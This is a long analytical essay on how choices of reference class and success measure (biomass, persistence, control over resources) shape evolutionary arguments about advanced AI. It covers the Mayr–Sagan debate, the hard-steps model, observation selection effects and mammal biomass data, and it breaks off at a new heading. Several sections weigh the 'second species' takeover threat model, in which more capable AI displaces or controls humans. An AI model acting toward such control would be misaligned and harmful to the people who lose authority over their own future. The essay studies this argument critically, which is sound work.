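# Reference classes and measures of success in evolutionary arguments about advanced AI

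## Reference classes and measures of evolutionary success

Evolutionary arguments about artificial intelligence use events in the history of life to predict what will happen once machines are more capable than people. One argument is that humans displaced many less intelligent animals, so a more intelligent AI may displace humans. Another is that bacteria have outlasted many intelligent animals, so intelligence may matter less than people think. Biologists, forecasters and people who work on AI safety all argue this way, and they reach opposite conclusions from the same fossil record.

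Much of the disagreement comes from unstated choices of comparison group and measure. Humans weigh several times as much as all wild mammals put together, so by mass they look very successful in that comparison. But they make up only about one ten-thousandth of the mass of life on Earth, and look insignificant compared with plants and bacteria. Changing the measure also changes the result. If success is measured by the number of living species, humans have one and beetles have several hundred thousand.

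### Many classes, one case

A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone assigns a new case in order to estimate its probability. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs within that set:

P(outcome | class) = cases in the class where the outcome occurred ÷ all cases in the class

An insurer who wants to know how likely a driver is to crash next year counts the crashes among similar drivers, but the estimate depends on which similarities the insurer chooses. The English logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, each with its own frequency.

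*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a philosophers' puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attend, but only 10 of them paid. The crowd includes 10 former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only person there who is both a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. The probability that he sneaked in without paying is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the former Boy Scouts, and 33% based on the Canadians.

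(These particular numbers do contain an answer. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven payers, one too many, unless one man appears in both groups. So Alfred paid. But no choice of class gets anyone there; it takes working out how the figures fit together. If 12 people had paid instead of 10, the trick would fail and the three percentages would stand almost as before.)

According to Roth and Tolbert, the problem arises exactly when a case lies in two classes, neither class contains the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. Where one class does contain the other, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. His rule doesn't help when the classes merely overlap, as scouts and Canadians do. Narrowing the class also quickly leaves too few cases. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a forecaster with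 a strong tournament record, applies the rule to the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, then aged 37. Life expectancy for men in North Korea is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. The most relevant class seems to be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that a version of the problem arises for all the main accounts of probability, including those that define it as a frequency and those that define it as a person's degree of belief. Some variants escape it, but only by constraining belief so little that it is unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. Hájek also separates two problems that are usually treated as one. The metaphysical problem is what the probability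 of an event really is. He answers that an event has a probability only given something else, so 99% and 10% for Alfred do not contradict each other. The practical problem is which of these numbers a person should act on, and Hájek concedes that it remains.

The reference class problem also applies to AI. Human extinction caused by AI might count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe befalling a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* lists these three descriptions and concludes that each suggests a different probability and that there is no principled way to choose among them.

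Insurers can manage the reference class problem because they make many predictions. Suppose two mortality models predict different death rates for a large group of customers. The insurer can wait a year, count the deaths in that group, and correct whichever model was wrong. Roth and Tolbert show that repeating this procedure removes large disagreements between models that fit the data equally well. The procedure doesn't help with a forecast about a single case, and the arrival of AI more capable than humans is effectively one.

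### What counts as doing well

A base rate also needs an outcome to count, and "success" has at least six meanings in arguments from evolution.

| Measure | What it counts | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass | Total mass of a group's living members, often in tonnes of carbon | How much living matter does the group make up? |
| Headcount | Living individuals | How many of them are there? |
| Persistence | Time before a species or lineage goes extinct | How long does it last? |
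| Diversity | Species in the group, or the variety among them | Into how many forms has it branched? |
| Gene frequency | One variant's share of all copies of a gene in a population | Is this variant spreading at the expense of its rivals? |
| Control over resources | Share of land, energy or other resources that a group directs | Who decides how the resources get used? |

Different measures of evolutionary success can easily give different rankings. A five-tonne elephant weighs as much as a billion ants of five milligrams each, so two species with equal biomass can differ a billionfold in population. A group can also rank high on diversity but low on persistence if it produces many species that each last only a short time.

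Gene frequency is the measure closest to the theory of natural selection, but it differs from the others because it doesn't show how well a species is doing. The related concept of inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. It compares rivals within a population, so it can't rank beetles against humans. A gene can also become more frequent while the population declines. Suppose 100 of 1,000 animals carry a variant of a gene, and a drought leaves 400 animals alive, including all 100 carriers. The share of carriers rises from 10% to 25%, although no new carriers have been born and the population has fallen by 60%.

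Control over resources is the hardest measure of success to define and the closest to what worries people about AI. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collects base rates for the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI at least as able as humans across the board). It uses several proxies for control, such as the share of land that humans use or have modified and the share of animal biomass made up of humans and their domesticated animals. None of these is quite the same as control. Control is still worth distinguishing from population size, because a group can be numerous and control nothing, as with chickens, which outnumber people.

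Even when the measure is fixed, the choice of threshold can change the answer substantially. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about 2% a year. With a threshold of 10% of the population, the same historical record gives a rate of 0.2% a year.

### Four choices in an evolutionary argument

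Anyone who argues from evolution to AI chooses a measure of success and a reference class, usually without saying so. They also choose the unit whose success they measure and the assumption that justifies applying the result to machines.

Evolutionary success can be measured for a gene, an individual, a species or a lineage, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. Whether dinosaurs count as extinct depends on this choice. Every dinosaur species alive 70 million years ago is gone, but the lineage survives in some ten thousand species of birds. Arguments that compare bacteria with humans often use a different unit for each. Bacteria are a lineage more than three billion years old, while *Homo sapiens* is one species of about 300,000 years. Comparing bacteria with animals instead makes both sides lineages. Bacteria are still older, but by a factor of about five rather than ten thousand.

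The second species argument, which some writers call the gorilla problem, holds that AI more capable than humans could do to humans what humans did to other animals. The unit is the species, and the measure could be persistence (whether the other animals died out) or control (who decides what happens to them). The two measures give different results for gorillas, which still exist but whose future depends largely on human decisions. The reference class could be large animals that met human hunters for the first time, all mammals, or all species living alongside humans. Someone who calculates the extinction rate for the large animals will get a much more frightening number than someone who calculates it for all species, even if both calculate correctly.

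The remaining premise is the transfer assumption, that what held in the biological cases will hold for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) challenge this kind of assumption in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecast from past cases is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced those cases and the process that will produce the new one. Coin tosses are very similar to one another. For car accidents, they suggest, a different set of past data might shift the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, they see the similarity as too weak to provide any usable reference class, though they grant that this is a matter of degree. They cite animal extinction as one of the failed attempts, because it gives no evidence about whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose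 control of it.

This objection seems right against someone who takes a percentage from the extinction record and applies it to AI. It has less force against someone who uses the animal cases to support a general claim, such as that more capable agents tend to take resources from less capable ones, and then argues separately that the claim covers machines. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow that past catastrophes can yield qualitative insight.

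An example in Lohn's (2026) *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* ("P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) illustrates the transfer assumption. Someone has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But the three hidden faces could all be blank or all be stars, so the chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the higher one Plausibility, and the gap between them ignorance. Answering "one in three" assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Applying a base rate from animals to AI likewise assumes that AI resembles the cases observed so far, which are all biological.

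### The outside view and "reference class tennis"

Forecasters describe this disagreement in terms of inside and outside views. Someone who takes the inside view reasons from the details of the case at hand, and someone who takes the outside view looks at how similar cases turned out. *Inside vs. outside view* gives an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo, in which a forecaster can predict how long a team will need to design a school curriculum by studying the team and its plan, or by finding out how long earlier teams took. Forecasters are usually advised to start with the outside view. In a passage of the book *Superforecasting* quoted by Econlib, a forecaster estimating whether a particular family owns a pet should begin with the 62% of American households that do, and only then consider what is known about the family.

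Experiments support this advice. In one study, students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it. Asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline, which would have been an accurate prediction.

People have disputed whether any of this carries over to AI for more than twenty years. On a mailing list in October 2005, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, said that no past situations were similar enough to permit an outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that one could use the class of all occasions on which someone predicted an event supposedly unlike anything before it, and count how often such events happened. Yudkowsky objected in the same thread that one can't make up a class that isn't immediately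 obvious and then call it an outside view.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, coined the name "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side puts the same case in a different reference class, and gave three examples. One commenter had classed an intelligence explosion (AI that rapidly improves itself) with beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had come true. Robin Hanson, an economist, had put it in a series with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and extrapolated to a next era in which growth would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, it would contain the origin of life and the shift from evolutionary to human design, and he concluded from these cases that people who expect more of the same end up looking foolish. Whichever of the three turned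 out right, its supporter could say afterwards that the case had obviously belonged in that class.

He thinks the outside view works when a new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another, as with homework or another ball from the same barrel. For self-improving AI, he would rather reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions. Hanson replied in the comments that the two views lie on a continuum, since inside views also rely on abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". He thought it sensible to compare the track records of the abstractions each side uses.

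Freitas-Groff finds the complaint about reference class tennis informative, but he doesn't think it comes close to defeating the method. He argues that some classes are plainly more plausible than others, and that the spread of answers is also informative. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Comparing classes also shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. In his collection, the more weight someone gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worried that person should be. *Multitudinous outside views* also advises consulting several classes, but warns that each class depends on some model of how the world works.

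For any such list, I think that reply succeeds only to the extent that the classes can be wrong independently. Ten base rates drawn from ten groups of animals all depend on the transfer assumption, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. If that assumption is false, all ten fail together, and their close agreement means very little.

### Who is left to observe

Even a perfectly chosen reference class can be distorted by an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories leave anyone to observe them. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* repeats a common remark, that the base rate for human extinction is zero, and concludes that estimates of the threat from technology ought to start there. But anyone alive to check the record would find no human extinctions in it, whatever the risk had been. This undermines what would otherwise look like overwhelming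 evidence for a low risk. If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 100 per century throughout the roughly 3,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*, the chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a trillion, against about 74% if the risk had been 1 in 10,000.

Researchers disagree about how much to correct for this bias. A long record of human survival may still be some evidence that the risk of extinction was low, because if the risk had been high, most people who ever looked at the record would have lived early in the history of the species and found a short one. The bias affects records of other species less, because people can dig up the remains of animals that died out. It is worst when estimating how often evolution produces intelligence, because every observer will find that it did so on their own planet, even if it happened on only one planet in a trillion.

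## Does intelligence pay? The 1995 debate between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan

In 1995 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated in the newsletter *Bioastronomy News* whether it was worth listening for radio signals from other civilizations, as part of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). The Planetary Society, a space organisation Sagan had co-founded, later reprinted the exchange as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*. Most of it is about how often evolution produces a species as intelligent as humans, and whether intelligence is an advantage.

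### Mayr's count

Mayr accepted that life probably exists on other planets. He listed eight conditions for SETI to succeed and rated six of them improbable. He thought the least likely was that life elsewhere would evolve towards high intelligence. Multiplying the six together, he wrote, gives "an improbability of astronomic dimensions". But he never gave numbers, and the conclusion depends on them. If each of the six had a 1 in 10 chance, the product would be one in a million, and the 400 billion stars of the Milky Way would still yield 400,000 successes, on the generous assumption that every star has one suitable planet. At 1 in 100 each, they would yield less than one.

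Mayr bases his argument that high intelligence rarely evolves on the history of life on Earth. For about 2 billion years there were only bacteria and similar simple cells, in perhaps 50 to 100 lineages, and none became intelligent. Cells with a nucleus appeared about 1.8 billion years ago and gave rise to fungi, plants and animals. Of the 60 to 80 early animal lineages, only the one that includes vertebrates led to high intelligence. Among vertebrates, only mammals evolved it, and among mammals, only one of about 24 orders did.

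Mayr then estimated that as many as 50 billion species may have existed since life began, assuming that 30 million are alive today and that the average species lasts about 100,000 years. Only one of them founded a civilization, whereas eyes evolved independently scores of times.

Mayr's figure of 50 billion species requires an average of about 1.3 million species alive at any time, an assumption he doesn't state. If there had always been 30 million species, each lasting 100,000 years, the whole set would have been replaced 38,000 times in 3.8 billion years, for a total of about 1.1 trillion. The lower average is a reasonable guess, since life was much less varied for most of its history.

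The lifespan is also open to question. In Harvard Magazine's *E.O. Wilson on mammalian evolution* (2016), the biologist E. O. Wilson gives averages from half a million years for mammals to tens of millions for ants and trees. Mayr's answer to figures like these was that palaeontologists mostly find widespread, long-lived species, which are probably exceptional. Substituting half a million years would cut his total to 10 billion species, and 10 million years would cut it to 500 million. One success in 500 million still sounds hopeless, so his argument depends little on the lifespan and far more on the choice of what to count.

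| Unit | Number, by Mayr's figures | Share that reached human-level intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Species that ever lived | up to 50 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Species alive today | 30 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Animal phyla (the broadest groups of animals) | at least 28 | 1 in 28 or fewer |
| Orders of mammals | about 24 | 1 in 24 |
| Planets known to have life | 1 | 1 in 1 |

Dividing by the number of species makes almost any evolutionary innovation look extremely improbable. Estimates of how many times eyes evolved range from about 40 to 65, the upper figure in Astronomy (2015). Forty origins among 50 billion species is one per 1.25 billion, yet Mayr thought eyes were not at all improbable. He contrasted the forty origins of eyes with the single origin of intelligence, and the number of species doesn't affect that comparison because it is the same for both.

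Species are also not independent attempts at civilization. A new beetle species inherits nearly everything from the species it split from, including a body that will never build a radio telescope, so it should not be counted as another failed attempt.

### Not favoured, or hard to get

Mayr could think of only two reasons why high intelligence is so rare. Natural selection may not favour it, since millions of species do fine without it, or it may be extraordinarily difficult to acquire. Brains need a lot of energy, and he cited a suggestion that human ancestors had to leave the trees completely before mothers' arms were free to carry helpless babies while their brains finished growing. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about 5 million years ago, but the human lineage acquired its big brain less than 300,000 years ago.

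The two explanations have different implications for a species that is already highly intelligent. If selection doesn't favour intelligence, its disadvantages usually outweigh its benefits, and we shouldn't expect an intelligent species to do especially well. If intelligence is merely hard to acquire, its rarity isn't evidence about its value. The biologist's blog Why Evolution Is True (2011) classes human intelligence with feathers and elephants' trunks as things that evolved only once, and feathers are useful to birds despite their single origin.

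An experiment with fruit flies distinguishes between the two explanations, at least for simple learning. As The New York Times (2008) reported, the biologist Tadeusz Kawecki and his colleagues gave flies two flavours of jelly, one of them spiked with bitter quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the jelly that the flies should have learned to prefer. Within 15 generations, the time the flies needed to learn the difference fell from many hours to less than one. But the fast learners' larvae did worse when they had to compete for scarce food. These flies evolved better learning easily, so its absence in ordinary flies suggests that its disadvantages normally outweigh its benefits. The result may not extend to human-level intelligence, which could be both useful and very hard to evolve.

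In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) list other disadvantages of intelligence, including slower maturation. They also point out that learning is less useful to an animal likely to die young, because it has less time to use what it learns. So whether selection favours intelligence depends on the environment and on what the animal can already do.

Mayr's opening essay mostly suggests that high intelligence is hard to evolve, concluding that it seems to need a rare combination of favourable circumstances. In his answer to Sagan, however, he argues that bacteria, fungi and plants would have evolved smartness if it were better. That follows only if they could have evolved it. A plant's lack of a brain is no more evidence that brains aren't useful than a medieval army's lack of aircraft is evidence that aircraft aren't useful in war.

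### Sagan's reply

Sagan first objected that Mayr had defined the target too narrowly. SETI was looking for the functional equivalent of humans, meaning any creatures able to build and operate radio telescopes, whether they lived on land, in the sea or in the air. Each evolutionary path to such a creature may be very unlikely, but there may be many paths. With a million independent paths, each having a one in a million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Sagan's reply is weakened by the fact that nobody knows how many paths there are. Earth has one completed path and some partial ones, such as the tool-making of chimpanzees and bonobos, which Sagan mentions.

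His second objection was that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", with the qualification "other things being equal". He also saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Mayr left out the qualification when he quoted the remark in order to refute it. The success of plants and bacteria is good evidence against the unqualified claim, which implies that lineages will generally get smarter. Sagan's actual claim is almost certainly true, but it is little help in predicting whether lineages will get smarter, because brains always have drawbacks and other things are never equal.

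Sagan also accused Mayr of inconsistency. If we can extrapolate from Earth, then other planets should produce technological species too, since Earth produced one with billions of years still to go. If we can't extrapolate from one planet, then Mayr's one-in-50-billion figure is also unjustified. This seems right as a criticism of Mayr's count, but it is a much weaker argument for intelligent aliens because of the observation selection effect, which neither man raised.

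Sagan had more evidence about the origin of life. Life appeared soon after asteroids stopped battering the young Earth, and he took this as a sign that it starts easily, though he called this only a plausibility argument from a single example. A statistical analysis by the astronomer David Kipping supports him. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on Intelligent Life in the Universe* (2020), Kipping found the hypothesis that life is common at least nine times as likely as the hypothesis that it is rare. But intelligence took almost 4 billion years longer to appear, so the same reasoning does not support Sagan on intelligence, which is what he and Mayr disagreed about.

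### The "lethal mutation"

Many people know a different version of Mayr's argument, in which intelligence endangers the species that has it. In a talk titled *Human intelligence and the environment*, the linguist and political writer Noam Chomsky (2010) said Mayr had basically argued "that intelligence is a kind of lethal mutation". In this version, the organisms that succeed either mutate quickly, like bacteria, or keep to a fixed niche, like beetles. Success declines as intelligence rises, and humans probably won't last long.

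Neither the phrase "lethal mutation" nor the ranking with bacteria and beetles at the top appears in the debate. Chomsky introduced the phrase in a later essay, *Prospects for Survival*, where he quotes Mayr's statement that life on Earth refutes the idea that it is better to be smart and adds, "In other words, what we call intelligence may be a lethal mutation." Mayr had argued that high intelligence rarely evolves and that most organisms do well without it, but neither claim implies that it kills the species that acquire it.

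Mayr said that civilizations are inevitably short-lived, referring to the twenty or so civilizations of the past 10,000 years, such as the Sumerian and the Maya. The human species survived the end of these civilizations. He also used 100,000 years as an average species lifetime to estimate how many species there had been. Chomsky compares this figure with the age of modern humans and suggests that we may have outlived our allotted time, but an average lifetime doesn't limit how long a particular species can last.

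The stronger version has kept spreading. Slijepcevic, in *The Astrobiological Cat*, says Mayr argued that human smartness is an obstacle to evolutionary longevity because advanced technology brings risks such as nuclear war. Resilience's *Are we too smart for our own good?* (2025) says he concluded late in life that high intelligence may be a lethal mutation. Chomsky's worry about nuclear weapons and climate change may well be justified, but it needs separate evidence, because a count of species that never became intelligent doesn't support it.

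### Why our own existence says so little

Shulman and Bostrom came to the same question through an argument about AI. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec had argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers should be able to produce it too. That argument assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom compare a case in which most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one in which only one in 10^1000 does. Because of the observation selection effect, a civilization in either case would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet.

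A simple model shows how much a single origin can reveal. Suppose that a planet like Earth produces an average of λ independent origins of human-level intelligence over a history as long as ours, and that one origin doesn't affect the others. Among planets with at least one origin, the share with exactly one is

λ ÷ (e^λ − 1)

If λ is 5, only about 3% of those planets have exactly one origin, so our apparent uniqueness is evidence against intelligence being that easy to evolve. If λ is 1, the share is 58%. If λ is 0.001, it is 99.95%, and smaller values bring it even closer to 100%. So we can't tell from Earth's one such species whether intelligence is somewhat rare or extremely rare, which is the distinction Mayr wanted to draw.

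The right conclusion to draw from this depends on an unresolved dispute in the theory of observation selection effects. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates 10 people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of a reference class of observers. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01), or about 99%. If you add the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails is then 100 times as likely as heads before you look at your room number, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even.

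Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence is very strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepts this assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, even if the other evidence made extreme difficulty a trillion trillion times as probable as the alternative. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the assumption. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our existence supports neither side, so we have to rely on other evidence.

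The best such evidence comes from animals outside the human line, because our existence didn't require them to be clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use, and crows and elephants also became clever independently. This makes it unlikely that getting from the first nervous systems to crow-level intelligence required enormous luck. However, all these animals inherited nervous systems from a shared ancestor, so the lucky event could have come earlier, just as eyes in very different animals rely on some of the same ancient genes. These animals also provide no evidence that the last stretch, from crow-level to human intelligence, is easy.

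### Were there any hard steps?

Timing is another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. If evolution typically needed much less time to produce intelligent observers, he reasoned, we should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it needed about the same time, the match between biology and the life of a star would be a coincidence. Carter concluded that evolution typically needs far longer than a star's life, so most planets run out of time and the rare successes tend to come late.

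In his model, the delay comes from a few "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the time available. The chance of completing one such step grows roughly in proportion to time t, so the chance of completing n of them in sequence grows as t^n. Among planets that finish before a deadline T, the share that finish by time t is therefore

(t ÷ T)^n

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of successful planets would have completed them as early as Earth did, and his formula gives about 1% for twenty steps. If the model is right, the number of hard steps is small, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them falls in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

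The most thorough recent challenge to the model is *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in *Science Advances* in February 2025. Mills and colleagues examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, complex animals, and *Homo sapiens*. They reject Carter's reason for ruling out quick evolution, though they don't claim to have refuted him. They argue that humans could have arrived late because the early Earth was unfit for complex cells and animals, and that each step may have followed fairly readily once conditions allowed it.

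Biologists usually treat these five steps as improbable because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is that a step happened more than once, but the evidence was lost. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthesizing bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. It has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If such a small group had died out a billion years ago, almost certainly nobody would know it had existed.

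The second explanation is that the first lineage to evolve a trait prevents others from evolving it. Early oxygen-producing bacteria may have outcompeted every later rival before it could fully evolve the same chemistry. Humans may similarly have dominated the niche for intelligent tool-users and driven out others, though researchers still dispute whether humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction.

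Mayr gave two reasons why human-level intelligence is rare, but he left out another possible reason, that the first species to reach it shuts out the others. If that is why it is unique, its uniqueness is a sign of how powerful it is. The known facts don't settle whether this happened. The geological explanation for our late arrival also doesn't show that intelligence is common, because the environmental changes that made complex life possible, such as the rise of oxygen, could themselves have been lucky.

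### The premise it tests and the one it doesn't

People arguing about AI often assume that selection generally favours intelligence, so that competition will keep producing more capable systems. Mayr's evidence counts against this as a general rule of biology. Most lineages have never evolved much intelligence, and the fruit flies show that selection may not favour even an improvement in learning that places little burden on the animal. But this is weak evidence about AI, because developers select for capability on purpose and pay for it themselves. They also don't have to wait for evolution to repeat itself. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems within a single year would take at least 10^31 operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer managed 10^16. Developers trained today's AI systems on human-made data, without any such simulation.

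The second species argument depends on what happens to everyone else once a far more capable agent exists, while Mayr's count concerns only the chance that such an agent evolves. Sagan came closer to the issue in a passing remark about the Aztecs, who might eventually have built radio telescopes if Europeans hadn't destroyed their civilization. "Slightly more capable species and civilizations may be able to eliminate the competition," he wrote. Mayr's reply didn't address this point, which would be no less likely to be true even if all 50 billion species in his count had failed to evolve intelligence.

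## Human success by weight, headcount and number of species

Mayr and Sagan disagreed about how often intelligence evolves. Many people further assume that intelligence has made humans the most successful species on Earth. If so, humans are the best evidence that intelligence helps a species succeed, and we might expect a more intelligent AI to do even better. Biologists have now counted and weighed enough of the living world to test that assumption.

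### The human share of life

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated the mass of every kingdom of life in tonnes of carbon, so that differences in water content wouldn't distort the comparison. A live animal weighs about six times as much as the carbon in it. For most groups, they took local samples, such as counts of cells in seawater, and extrapolated to the whole planet using conditions mapped worldwide, such as temperature or depth. Where independent methods disagreed, they usually took the geometric mean. They estimated that all life contains about 550 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon, including 450 in plants, 70 in bacteria and 0.06 in humans.

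Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, later re-estimated the total live weight of mammals at 390 million tonnes for humans, 630 million for livestock, 20 million for wild land mammals and 40 million for wild marine mammals. The table gives the shares calculated from both sets of figures.

| Comparison group | Total mass | Humans | Humans and livestock |
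|---|---|---|---|
| All life | 550 Gt carbon | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Animals | 2 Gt carbon | 3% | 8% |
| Vertebrates | 0.87 Gt carbon | 7% | 18% |
| Mammals (2018) | 0.17 Gt carbon | 36% | 96% |
| Mammals (2023) | 1.08 Gt live weight | 36% | 94% |

The human share rises more than three-thousandfold between the first row and the last, although the number of humans is the same throughout.

The rows also differ in reliability. The total for animals could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, so the human share of animal mass could be from 0.6% to 15%. The human share of mammal mass is much more certain, because people and cattle make up most of the total and governments count both. The 2023 census estimates 13 to 38 million tonnes of wild land mammals and 20 to 80 million tonnes of marine mammals. Across both ranges, the human share varies only from 34% to 37%.

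Much of the mass in the first row is also inert. About 70% of plant mass is stems and trunks, and about 90% of bacterial mass lies deep underground, where cells can take thousands of years to replace themselves. Excluding this mass raises the human share of life from 0.01% to about 0.03%.

A fairer objection to the first row is that it compares one species with whole kingdoms. Wiens (2021), in *Vast (but avoidable) underestimation of global biodiversity*, puts the number of named animal species at about 1.3 million. Dividing the mass of all animals by that number gives an average of about 1,500 tonnes of carbon per species. Humans have 60 million tonnes, or 40,000 times the average. Bar-On and colleagues mention only cattle and Antarctic krill, a small shrimp-like crustacean with about 50 million tonnes, as single animal species of comparable mass. So humans are at or near the top among animal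 species by mass, even though they are a tiny fraction of the mass of life.

### What happened to wild mammals after 1850

The human share of mammal mass has grown quickly. In *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, Greenspoon, Ramot and colleagues (2025) estimate that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the mass of wild mammals has fallen by more than half.

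News coverage often gives a steeper fall. The Weizmann Institute of Science's press release, *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), puts it at about 70%, from 200 million tonnes to 60 million. The 200 million is rounded. The release gives 130 million tonnes for marine mammals in 1850, and the estimate for land mammals was about 50 million. That makes a total of 180 million, and a fall of 67%. Because the data are this rough, the paper's "more than 2-fold" describes the fall better.

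The estimate of human biomass is fairly reliable. The researchers multiplied historical population figures by average body weight, which has risen by about 30% since 1850. Pinnock (2025), in *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals*, reports an increase from 50 million tonnes to 420 million. For whales and seals, the researchers used a model that combines catch records with population estimates.

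The figures for wild land mammals are much weaker. The researchers found historical numbers for only 37 of about 6,400 species, all of them large. For the rest, as Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) explains, they assumed that the mass hadn't changed. The whole estimated decline, from 50 million tonnes to 20 million, comes from those 37 species, and the true decline was probably larger. Elephants account for more than half of the estimated decline. African elephants alone weighed about 20 million tonnes in 1850, whereas all elephants now weigh less than 2 million.

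Humans and their animals gained about 900 million tonnes over this period, more than four times what all wild mammals weighed at the start. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) attributes the growth to fossil fuels, synthetic fertilisers, more productive crops and cleared land. So most of the new mass came from resources that wild mammals had never used, and wild mammals declined anyway. Their decline weakens the argument, sometimes made, that humans would be safe if AI made the economy grow fast enough to provide for everyone.

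The total mass of marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, but only about 2% of their species (two or three, compared with about 137 living today) are recorded as having gone extinct. Whalers mainly hunted the largest species, which once made up 80% of marine mammal mass, and the International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling in 1986, before any great whale species had gone extinct. If marine mammals are the reference class for what happens to animals when a more capable species begins to exploit them, the outcome looks mild when measured by persistence and disastrous when measured by biomass.

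### Movement as a measure

On land, humans do best when measured by biomass movement, which is a group's total mass multiplied by the distance its members travel in a year. In *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) put the human figure at about 4,000 billion tonne-kilometres, around 40 times that of all wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined. Even with the upper estimate for the animals, the human figure is six times the animals' total.

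The result changes if we include the sea. The movement of marine animals totals about 30,000 billion tonne-kilometres, more than seven times the human figure, even though fishing and whaling have reduced it from about 80,000 billion in 1850.

The comparison also depends on what counts as movement. About four-fifths of human movement takes place in vehicles, so the total includes passengers who are sitting still. Walking accounts for 600 billion tonne-kilometres, which probably still exceeds the movement of all wild land animals, although the upper bound for those animals is 700 billion. On the other hand, Rosenberg and colleagues leave out the mass of the vehicles. Passenger cars alone would add about 40,000 billion tonne-kilometres, more than the movement of all the animals in the sea.

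Humans can also be compared with other animals by energy use. Human transport uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as the world's fish use to swim. Most of the transport energy comes from fuel rather than food, so this measure reflects what people can get machines to do, and is closer to control over resources than to biomass.

### The disputed starting point

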